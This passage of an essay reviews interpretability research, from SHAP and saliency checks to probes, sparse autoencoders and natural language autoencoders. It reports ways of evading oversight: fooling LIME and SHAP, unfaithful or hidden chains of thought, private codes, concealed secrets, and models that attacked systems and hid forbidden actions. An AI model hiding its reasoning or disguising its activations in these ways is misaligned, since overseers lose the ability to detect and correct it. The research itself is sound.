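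| Order | Points added by debt | Points added by late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| Late payments first | 50 − 20 = 30 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 25 | 15 |

SHAP uses the average over all orders, so debt gets 25 points and late payments get 15, which add up to 40. These averages are called Shapley values, after a method in game theory for dividing the gains of a group among its members. If F is the set of all features and v(S) is the output when the model knows only the features in S, then feature i gets

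φᵢ = Σ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, each of the two terms has a weight of ½, as in the table.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only way to give each feature one number while meeting three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's output for the case, a missing feature must get zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features, its number must not fall.

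This result leaves open how to compute v(S). Most networks cannot run with the debt left blank, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other people's records and averages the outputs, usually assuming that the features are independent. It may therefore combine an applicant's age of 19 with someone else's thirty years in the same job. SHAP also works from a sample of the sets because there are too many to try them all (20 features have over a million).

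### Saliency maps that do not depend on the network

If a saliency map explains a network, it should change when the network is damaged. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two ways. The first test replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back, and compared the maps before and after. The second trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95 per cent of them. This network did no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should look nothing like those of a network trained on the correct labels.

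The gradient and GradCAM maps passed. Guided Backpropagation and a combination of it with GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed when every parameter was random. Integrated Gradients fell in between. After several layers had been randomized, people could still make out the outline of a bird in its map, but the signs of the pixel values were no longer related to those in the original map. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures much like those of the methods that failed.

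Users had judged these maps largely by eye, and a map that traces a bird's outline looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird". But the checks can only rule methods out, because a map that changes with the network may still misrepresent it.

### Hiding a model's use of race

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer can control the explanations these two methods produce. Both methods create strange, altered records, such as the 19-year-old with thirty years in a job, and the developer trains a detector to tell them from real ones. The system then uses a biased model for records the detector classifies as real and a harmless model for the rest. LIME and SHAP mostly send the system altered records, so their explanations mostly describe the harmless model.

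In one experiment, with data on 6,172 defendants from Florida, the biased model used only race, predicting that every African American defendant would reoffend and that nobody else would. The harmless model used an invented feature unrelated to race. Slack and colleagues repeated the experiment with data on crime in American communities, where race was again the hidden feature, and with German credit data, where it was gender. The table shows how often the trick made the explanation rank a harmless feature first instead of the hidden one.

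| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Florida defendants | 100% | 84% |
| American communities | 100% | 100% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% |

The version that fooled LIME made the same predictions as the biased model on every real record, while the version that fooled SHAP did so on 75 to 91 per cent of them.

Simply counting the predictions for real defendants by race would have revealed this pattern at once, without any explanation method. In this case testing did better than explanation, and the 2017 counterfactual paper likewise predicted that large-scale statistics would be the best tool for finding systematic bias. But the count would not show whether race itself or something correlated with it was responsible.

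### When the methods disagree

Even when developers are honest, different methods can explain the same output differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six methods, including LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods, to the same outputs of the same models. For a small network trained on COMPAS data with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the eleven most important words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches of the image very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of only 0.001.

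Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements between explanations. One recalled two explanations of a loan refusal: in one, the applicant's bankruptcy counted towards refusal, and in the other it counted against refusal. In a separate study, the researchers showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

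The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while SHAP describes the difference from an average person, so a feature can score high on one and low on the other. But a refused applicant or a bank supervisor usually sees a single list of "the most important factors", with no note on what it measures.

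### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result that centres on the confusion between these two questions. The result concerns methods that are both complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output on some reference data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the number it would get if the model consisted only of that feature's function.

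The theorem needs two assumptions:

- There is room to vary the feature around the case in question, and some of the reference data lies outside that neighbourhood.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with a few straight pieces elsewhere. Networks of ordinary size, with units like those in the first section, meet this condition.

Suppose someone who sees only the attribution must decide between two possible behaviours near the case, for example whether the risk rises or falls with debt. By the theorem, no rule for deciding beats guessing in the worst case, so a rule that recognises 80 per cent of the models in which the risk rises recognises at most 20 per cent of those in which it falls. The proof keeps the model fixed near the case and changes it elsewhere, which can give the feature any attribution.

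For example, the two-unit credit network from the first section computes a risk score of 2·max(0, u − m) − 3·max(0, u + m − 1), where u is credit use and m is job history. An applicant with u = 0.6 and m = 0.8 scores −1.2, while a reference applicant with no credit use and no job history scores 0. Adding the applicant's credit use to the reference moves the score from 0 to 1.2, but adding it after job history moves the score from 0 to −1.2. SHAP averages these two changes, so it attributes zero to credit use and the whole −1.2 to job history. Yet if this applicant's credit use rose from 0.6 to 0.7, the score would fall to −1.5. If the reference applicant had the same long job history but no credit use, SHAP would instead attribute −1.2 to credit use and zero to job history.

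These numbers correctly divide up the difference between two applicants, but they do not show what would happen if the applicant changed something, which is probably what the applicant wants to know.

The theorem is about the worst case, so real networks might be easier to explain. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They moved one feature at a time up and down and reran the network to see whether raising the feature raised the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing on both questions. On simple tables of data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

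They recommend first settling on the exact question, then running the model many times to answer it. This amounts to testing, though of a single case rather than a whole population. It suggests that explaining and testing are less opposed for single outputs than premise 2 implies, because the most reliable way to answer a "what if" question is to try the change.

### Explanations from someone with an interest in the outcome

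When developers look for bugs in their own model, they want the truth and can try several methods. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, think post-hoc explanations are useful for this work. But a bank that refuses a loan and an applicant who may contest the refusal have opposing interests, and the bank produces the explanation.

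Even without a trick like the one Slack and colleagues devised, the bank can choose among many honest explanations. On the German credit data, which has 20 facts about each applicant, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. A bank that preferred not to mention age could pick one that leaves it out. It also chooses the explanation method and its settings, the reference group, and the model itself. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a more complex one agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where they agreed.

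A regulator could limit the bank's choices by fixing the method, settings and reference group in advance, but the bank could still pick among equally accurate models with different explanations. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for an output, so an auditor cannot simply check whether the explanation is the right one. The auditor can check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, but this usually requires enough access to test the decisions directly, in which case the explanation adds little. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to leave the deployer of a black box any discretion has to forbid the black box.

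### What later work has repaired

Most of these results are several years old, and researchers have worked on each of the weaknesses. Better design may fix one of them, the strange altered records. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. Its scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input, and the model must have been trained on inputs altered in that way. The second condition addresses the gap that Slack and colleagues exploited, because the model has then learned to handle altered inputs. But a developer has to build this in from the start, so it does not help with a network already in use. *SHLIME* (2025) instead tries to defend LIME and SHAP against the attack.

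Disagreement between explanation methods is harder to remove. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods give similar explanations of them. This would save data scientists some trouble, but the methods could agree and still be wrong.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no method can always rank closely correlated features by importance both faithfully and stably, unless it leaves their order undecided. Suppose that applicants' total debt and monthly repayments are closely correlated. Training could produce two equally accurate models, one that relies on debt and one that relies on repayments. A faithful ranking would put debt first for one model and repayments first for the other, but a stable ranking would have to be the same for both. The paper recommends combining several models in an ensemble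 as the best available compromise. This makes the ranking more stable, but a refused applicant wants to know about the particular model that made the decision.

Some researchers now explain outputs by the concepts inside a network instead of by its inputs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined SHAP scores for 116 features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from a model. The researchers strengthened or weakened each feature and compared the effects with the scores. The scores matched the size of the effects at about 0.26 and their direction at −0.05, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. An auditor would get a rough idea from these scores of which features matter, but would not know whether they count for or against an applicant.

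Researchers also still have no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures are sufficiency, which is how close the output stays when the model sees only the facts in the explanation, and comprehensiveness, which is how far the output moves when those facts are removed. For example, a model might start at a 20 per cent risk, add 30 percentage points if at least one of two credit bureaus reports a missed payment, and add 10 for high debt. An applicant with high debt and missed payments reported by both bureaus would then have a risk of 60 per cent.

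| Explanation | Risk with this fact alone | Risk without this fact |
|---|---|---|
| First bureau's report | 50% | 60% |
| High debt | 30% | 50% |

The bureau's report is the better explanation by sufficiency, because on its own it brings the risk to within 10 points of the real output. But high debt is better by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the risk by 10 points, while removing one report changes nothing because the other report is still there. Both measures are reasonable, so a company that is allowed to choose its measure can also choose which explanation passes.

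As of the end of 2026, premise 2 is well supported for post hoc explanations of single outputs. An overseer can use these explanations for hints about where to look, and can use counterfactuals to answer narrow questions reliably, but cannot take a list of important features as an account of why a deep network did something.

### Using a readable model instead

Rudin responds to these weaknesses by recommending inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Such a model is its own explanation, so there is no separate explanation that could be unfaithful. Her best-known example is a list of three rules an algorithm learned from the Florida data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On those data it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts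 about each defendant. If clerks get 1 per cent of those facts wrong, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error.

COMPAS is not a neural network, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it, so the comparison is with a secret formula. She also draws on a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, where different algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. The larger gains came from people who could read the results, notice problems in the data and correct them. She concludes that when the data are tables of meaningful facts, there is often no significant trade-off between accuracy and readability.

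Lenders use this sort of data, but it does not always support Rudin's claim. The opaque correction that Kanziga and colleagues added to a logistic regression raised its AUC by about 0.06, which may matter to a lender with many customers. A more carefully built interpretable model might close some of that gap, and Rudin's claim is about the best such model people can build, not an ordinary regression. She suggests that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, which would at least show how much accuracy, if any, the black box adds in each case.

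She accepts that deep networks have a large advantage for images, but thinks developers can build some forms of interpretability into them without losing accuracy. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image network designed so that its maps come from the model itself. When the researchers randomised its parameters, as Adebayo and colleagues had done, the maps changed a lot. This shows that the maps depend on the network, but does not measure the network's accuracy.

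Her proposal helps least with language. A scorecard cannot summarise a witness statement, and the "inherently interpretable" language models of 2026 are interpretable in a weaker sense than a list of three rules. Their designers aim for attributions that people can check, but a person could not read the whole model. Her advice therefore leaves premise 2 in place for general-purpose models, but removes much of the need for deep networks in decisions such as bail and perhaps credit.

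### Chains of thought

Many language models also write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer and looks like an explanation of it. Like any other explanation, it may be plausible without being a faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

Researchers test whether a chain of thought is faithful by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39 per cent. In most cases, then, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned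 what decided the answer. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

The experiment also uses a very simple influence. A model can copy a professor's answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about it. Harder tasks may be different. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group from several AI companies and research institutes, argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models often need the written text to carry intermediate results when a task takes many steps. Someone who reads the text could then notice a plan to cheat or cause harm, even if the text is an incomplete account of the model's reasons. They call this monitorability, a lower standard than faithfulness, and warn that it is fragile. The text may stop being informative if developers reward models for reasoning that looks good, or build models that reason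 in activations instead of words.

If a chain of thought describes a plan to cheat, an overseer has good reason to investigate. A chain of thought that contains nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that the model isn't cheating, since the models in the hint experiments usually left out the hint that had changed their answer. How often models leave out such influences is also unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through indirect tests with different assumptions. Their conclusions can vary across tasks and models, and the thesis describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

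## Reading the computation inside a network

A language model's chain of thought may leave out what decided its answer, but whatever did so must have passed through the model's activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify it from those activations. If they succeed soon enough, premise 2 (that explanation methods will not remove opacity in time) is false, even if explanations of single outputs remain poor.

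### Linear probes

The simplest method works only when the researcher already knows what to look for. A linear probe is a small formula that detects one chosen property in a network's activations. To build a probe for harmful intent, a researcher would:

1. Collect prompts and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. Run the model on every prompt and record the activations at one layer, a list of numbers a.
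3. Fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that 1/(1 + e^−(w·a + b)) comes out close to 1 for harmful prompts and close to 0 for harmless ones.
4. Apply the formula to new prompts.

Here w·a is the weighted sum of the activations, so this formula is the logistic regression that lenders use, with activations in place of facts about an applicant. In the two-unit layer from the section on opacity, a cat produced the activations (0.5, 0.87), a car (0.5, −0.87) and a tree (−1, 0). A probe with the weights (0.5, 0.87) gives the cat a score of 1 and the other two about −0.5, so any threshold between those scores picks out the cats. A probe takes so little computation that a company can run one on every prompt its model receives.

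*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, points out that probes need carefully chosen data and detect correlations, not causes. If all the harmful prompts in the training set are rude, the probe may detect rudeness instead of harm. A probe can also find a property that the network never uses. For example, a probe might recover an applicant's ethnicity from the activations of a credit network because postcode and income carry traces of it, even though the network's decisions depend only on income. To find out whether the network uses the property, a researcher has to intervene by removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the decisions change.

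### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can't reveal a property that nobody thought to label. Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They are small networks that learn to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few recurring patterns. Each pattern is a direction d, a list of numbers as long as the list of activations. For given activations a, the autoencoder computes a strength f for every direction, which is zero or positive, and rebuilds the activations as â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … Training adjusts the directions, and the formula for the strengths, to make this sum small:

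‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the real and the rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many directions at once, and λ sets how strongly. The program also fixes the length of the directions, because otherwise it could reduce the penalty just by making them longer and the strengths smaller. Researchers call a direction together with its strength a feature.

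The cat, car and tree directions show why the penalty is needed. An autoencoder could rebuild the activations for a cat as 1 × cat or as 2 × cat + 1 × car + 1 × tree. Because the three directions add up to zero, both give the same two numbers and have no reconstruction error. But with λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so training favours the first, which a person would call correct.

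Because of the penalty, the autoencoder does not quite reproduce the network, even in this ideal case. A strength of 0.95 for "cat" leaves an error of 0.0025 but lowers the penalty to 0.095. The total is 0.0975, which is less than the total for the exact answer.

Training finds the features, and people or other AI models then label them from the texts that activate them most. Amodei reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One was for hedging or hesitating, and another was for music that expresses discontent. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, and 30 million would be about 3 per cent of a billion.

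Researchers can test whether a feature does what its label suggests by turning it up or down. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, close to chance. They traced the fall to an interaction between harm-detection features and a refusal feature, which drew the model's attention away from the correct option. Turning down the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. The feature's label alone could not have established its role in the errors, and testing only the answers would have shown the drop but not its cause.

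The method has had serious setbacks. One is that the features seem to miss much of what the network computes. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when a researcher replaces the real activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the language model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The conversion into computing power is rough and autoencoders have changed since, but whatever the reconstruction leaves out is also missing from any audit that relies on it.

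Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that simple probes were better than autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The gap was clearest on prompts unlike those in the training data, where the team had hoped that autoencoder features would have an advantage. A probe requires somebody to have already named the property and labelled examples of it, so autoencoders could still be useful where nobody has. But a company that wants to block known kinds of misuse meets that requirement, and DeepMind's team gave autoencoder research a lower priority afterwards.

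Networks also produce too many feature activations to read. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) noted that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions, many of them about syntax and other matters irrelevant to safety. One remedy is to average the network's activations over a whole turn before decomposing them into features. When a model wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95, the ordinary features were mostly about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn in 77 per cent of cases. They were worse for telling one turn from nine others, with 74 per cent accuracy against 95 per cent for the ordinary features, because averaging loses the particular words.

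Autoencoders are needed only if a network's own units are too hard to interpret directly. If Cammarata is right that most of them aren't, auditors could study the units themselves and avoid the errors an autoencoder introduces.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a network takes from one prompt to its answer, which a list of active features does not show. The best-known example uses a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model could answer from a single memorised fact, or by first identifying the state as Texas. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku includes this intermediate step. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with a "capital" feature raises the score for "Austin".

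Researchers build such a graph as follows:

1. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a transcoder, which computes the output of the network's layers from features.
2. They run the prompt and record which features are active. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the network's, so that the two agree exactly on this prompt.
3. They hold fixed the network's attention, which determines how much each word draws on each earlier word. One feature's direct effect on another is then its strength multiplied by a connecting weight.
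4. They delete the weak links and group related features under one label.
5. They change some of the features in the original network and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Suppose the "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.6 towards "Austin", so it contributes 1.2. If "capital" contributes 0.8, "Dallas" directly contributes 0.3 and the error term contributes 0.2, the score for "Austin" is 2.5. Removing "Texas" should lower it to 1.3. If the score in the real network barely moves, the graph is wrong, even if it looks sensible. In the actual experiment, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model output "Sacramento".

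The Dallas example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in March 2025. The researchers estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanisms at work. An overseer who wants to know why a network refused a particular applicant can't count on getting such insight for that case. The model studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was also lightweight for its time.

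Two of the limits follow from how researchers build the graph. First, they hold attention fixed, so the graph doesn't show why the network drew on one word and not another. In July 2025, Anthropic published a partial remedy that explains attention patterns by interactions between features. Second, a transcoder can produce the same output as the network by a different method. The error terms don't reveal this because the outputs match. Only the interventions in step 5 can, and each needs a separate experiment.

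### Training a model to describe activations

A newer approach trains a language model to answer questions about activations. Anthropic published research on these models, called activation oracles, in December 2025. A researcher inserts activations from the model under study into the oracle's input and asks, for example, what language the text that produced them is in. The oracle learns from cases where the researcher already knows the answer.

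A question can also prompt the oracle to fabricate an explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question shifted the oracles' scores by about 10 per cent. One oracle, asked to explain a model's answer to a query about bypassing electronic locks, fabricated a reason involving memorable brand names.

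The main subject of their paper is a method that works without questions, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models, which start as copies of the one under study:

1. The verbaliser receives the activations h from one layer, at one word of a text, and writes a description of them.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a guess ĥ at the original activations.
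3. The training program computes the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².
4. It rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small errors, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better guesses.

The score is 1 minus the ratio of the autoencoder's error to the error from always guessing the average activations. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the autoencoder gives 3, the score is 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

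This procedure doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. The verbaliser and the reconstructor could develop a private code, and in some early runs the score rose while the descriptions turned into gibberish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly avoided this by first training both models on ordinary summaries of text and penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from ordinary language.

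The method helped the researchers trace a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. In five such conversations, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the model began writing it. The researchers therefore suspected the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English paired with answers still in the original language. A tester would have noticed the Russian answers but would have had much less idea where to look for the cause.

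An auditor may also want to know what changed when a developer adapted a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the difference between two models' activations. In tests on models trained to conceal a secret word, the descriptions revealed the word for most models. An autoencoder made for the original model usually worked on lightly modified versions without retraining.

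A simpler technique, the Jacobian lens, uses no second language model. It estimates how small changes in a middle layer affect the later computation, averages these effects over many texts, and uses the result to turn the layer's activations into a list of words. In October, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described an improved version that discards the noisiest cases before averaging and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The reader still has to work out how the listed words are connected.

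### How researchers check the descriptions

A fluent description of activations, like a chain of thought, could be plausible without being faithful. Nobody has an independent record of what the activations mean, so researchers check the descriptions indirectly.

One way to test a description of a model's activations is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but only in about half of the attempts.

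Perhaps adding anything about mice would have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this objection. The model had to name an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and made the same kind of adjustment, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not name any number.

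The details are less trustworthy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the text the model was reading. For a passage on Korean historical records, a description might name a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more often true if they concerned the general theme or recurred at several neighbouring words. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. All these checks concern claims about the text, which a reader can verify. An auditor most needs to check claims about what the model inferred or planned, and has nothing to compare those with.

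A description can score well on reconstruction and still contain false statements. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), an autoencoder released for an open model passes the reconstruction test by getting the gist right, so its descriptions can still be wrong in the details. The paper also reports that in an artificial setting where the truth was known exactly, pairs of verbalisers and reconstructors consistently developed private codes, so the reconstruction depended on false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for such codes in their own autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so those autoencoders probably relied on the ordinary meaning of the words, but every new autoencoder would need the same check.

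*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that more training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. The paper proposes a different training signal, based on the whole range of activations that would fit a description, which kept the benefit and slowed the growth in false details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing instead had an AI judge reward true claims and penalise false ones. This worked well as a short final phase of training, but using it throughout made the descriptions vague and full of hedges.

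Bazzani and Mossing also set tasks with known answers. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to name the native language of people who had written essays in English. It usually did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays, so the descriptions brought out information that was in the model but missing from its answers. A harder task was to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance on this task stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their changes to the method helped much.

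That second task is closer to what a refused applicant or a bank supervisor would ask for. A larger experiment by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), reported in *Would this change your answer?*, found the same weakness. AI agents searched for odd behaviour in ordinary use, then edited the prompt to find its cause. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce. After the agent renamed the program's inputs from the misleading "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

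The researchers then gave another AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of the three tools helped agents predict better than reading the conversation alone, for either of the main models studied, and the result held with agents from other companies. The tools sometimes improved the agents' answers but made them worse about as often. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated a causal link between them for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had an effect.

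The agents could not alter the model's activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment they had to predict. The result therefore doesn't count against interventions such as turning a feature down, only against overseeing a model by treating descriptions of its activations as reasons for its behavior. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) distinguishes identifying from explaining in its title.

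### A turn towards practical problems

Besides giving up autoencoders as a priority, Google DeepMind's team has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced this shift, made over the previous year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Under what they call pragmatic interpretability, the team starts with a safety problem that suits its skills and measures progress by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explained that this means testing ideas on today's models with tasks that stand in for the larger problem. If a simple probe does the task best, the team should use it. The team thinks interpretability is good at producing insights, including unexpected ones, but weak at being complete or precise.

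Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term programme to understand the mechanisms of networks fully. Over the past year it has moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey argues that interpretability has become more urgent because overseers may soon learn less from reading what models write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time.

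The two teams have changed their goals as well as their methods. A complete account of a network's mechanisms would have removed its opacity. But monitoring activations for signs of trouble, or finding the cause of one incident, can succeed while most of the network stays unexplained.

### What Amodei and Nanda expected

In April 2025, Amodei described the long-term goal as something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up very likely to find a wide range of faults, from lying and power-seeking to weaknesses in a model's safeguards. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this goal within five to ten years. He also gave Anthropic the nearer goal of reaching a point by 2027 where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". He worried that this would be too late, because he thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

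Nanda replied in May 2025 that no current line of research was on course to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He had once believed that interpretability would. He gave several reasons:

- The tools make errors, and the part of the network that they fail to capture may be the part that matters.
- Finding no mechanism for deception does not prove that there is none. Nobody knows whether understanding 90 per cent of a network would be enough, or 99.99 per cent.
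- Researchers have no good measure of how much they have understood, so they can't tell how close they are.
- A sufficiently capable model might learn to disguise its own activations.

One answer to the second point is to discard whatever nobody understands. If researchers could explain 99.9 per cent of a network, they could run only that part and leave out any deception hidden in the rest. But if the explanation is made of features, the exact strengths of those features may hold information that no label describes. A network made of countless small rules may also behave in ways that nobody could foresee from reading the rules one at a time.

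Nanda thought testing had equally deep problems, and accused those who hoped to rely on interpretability of holding the two to different standards. He recommended combining many imperfect safeguards, including interpretability. He was also unsure of his pessimism, especially about what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Nanda suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. A method that caught nine problems out of ten would meet Amodei's goal for 2027 but fall far short of 99.9 per cent.

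As of December 2026, Anthropic has not reached the 2027 goal. It has less than four weeks left if "by 2027" means before the year begins, or about a year on the most generous reading. The company's researchers have found real faults with these tools, such as the mistranslated training data. But the tools did not help in the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, which is the best published evidence on natural behaviour, and the break-ins that Lindsey mentions were investigated after they happened. A check-up that reliably detected most problems should have warned of at least some of them. Amodei's longer forecast runs to between 2030 and 2035, and nothing so far refutes it.

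### Finding faults, ruling them out and proving a bound

People who disagree about whether interpretability "works" often have different standards in mind. The lowest standard is that it helps researchers find some faults that would otherwise go unnoticed or unexplained, and current methods meet it. A false alarm wastes time but does little harm, because researchers can check any suspicion by running an experiment or searching the training data, as in the case of the Russian answers.

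Ruling out a whole class of faults is much harder, for example showing that a credit network never uses ethnicity. The overseer has to rely on the method having found nothing, so how often it misses a fault is crucial. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 networks have a certain fault, and a method detects 80 of them without false alarms. Of the 920 networks it clears, 20 still have the fault. That is about 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent before screening, and may be low enough for some uses.

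The overseer needs to know how often a tool detects faults, but researchers can measure this only on faults they know about, usually ones they planted themselves. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested had all been useful in earlier experiments with planted behaviour. A tool that detects 80 per cent of planted faults may therefore detect far fewer of those that arise by themselves.

The highest standard is a mathematical proof that a network's error rate stays below some figure. Testing can prove this only by trying every possible input. Jason Gross and colleagues showed in 2024 how understanding a network's mechanism can shorten the proof. They trained small networks to pick out the largest number in a short list. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 17 million. A computer can try them all, but each number added to the list multiplies the work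 by 64.

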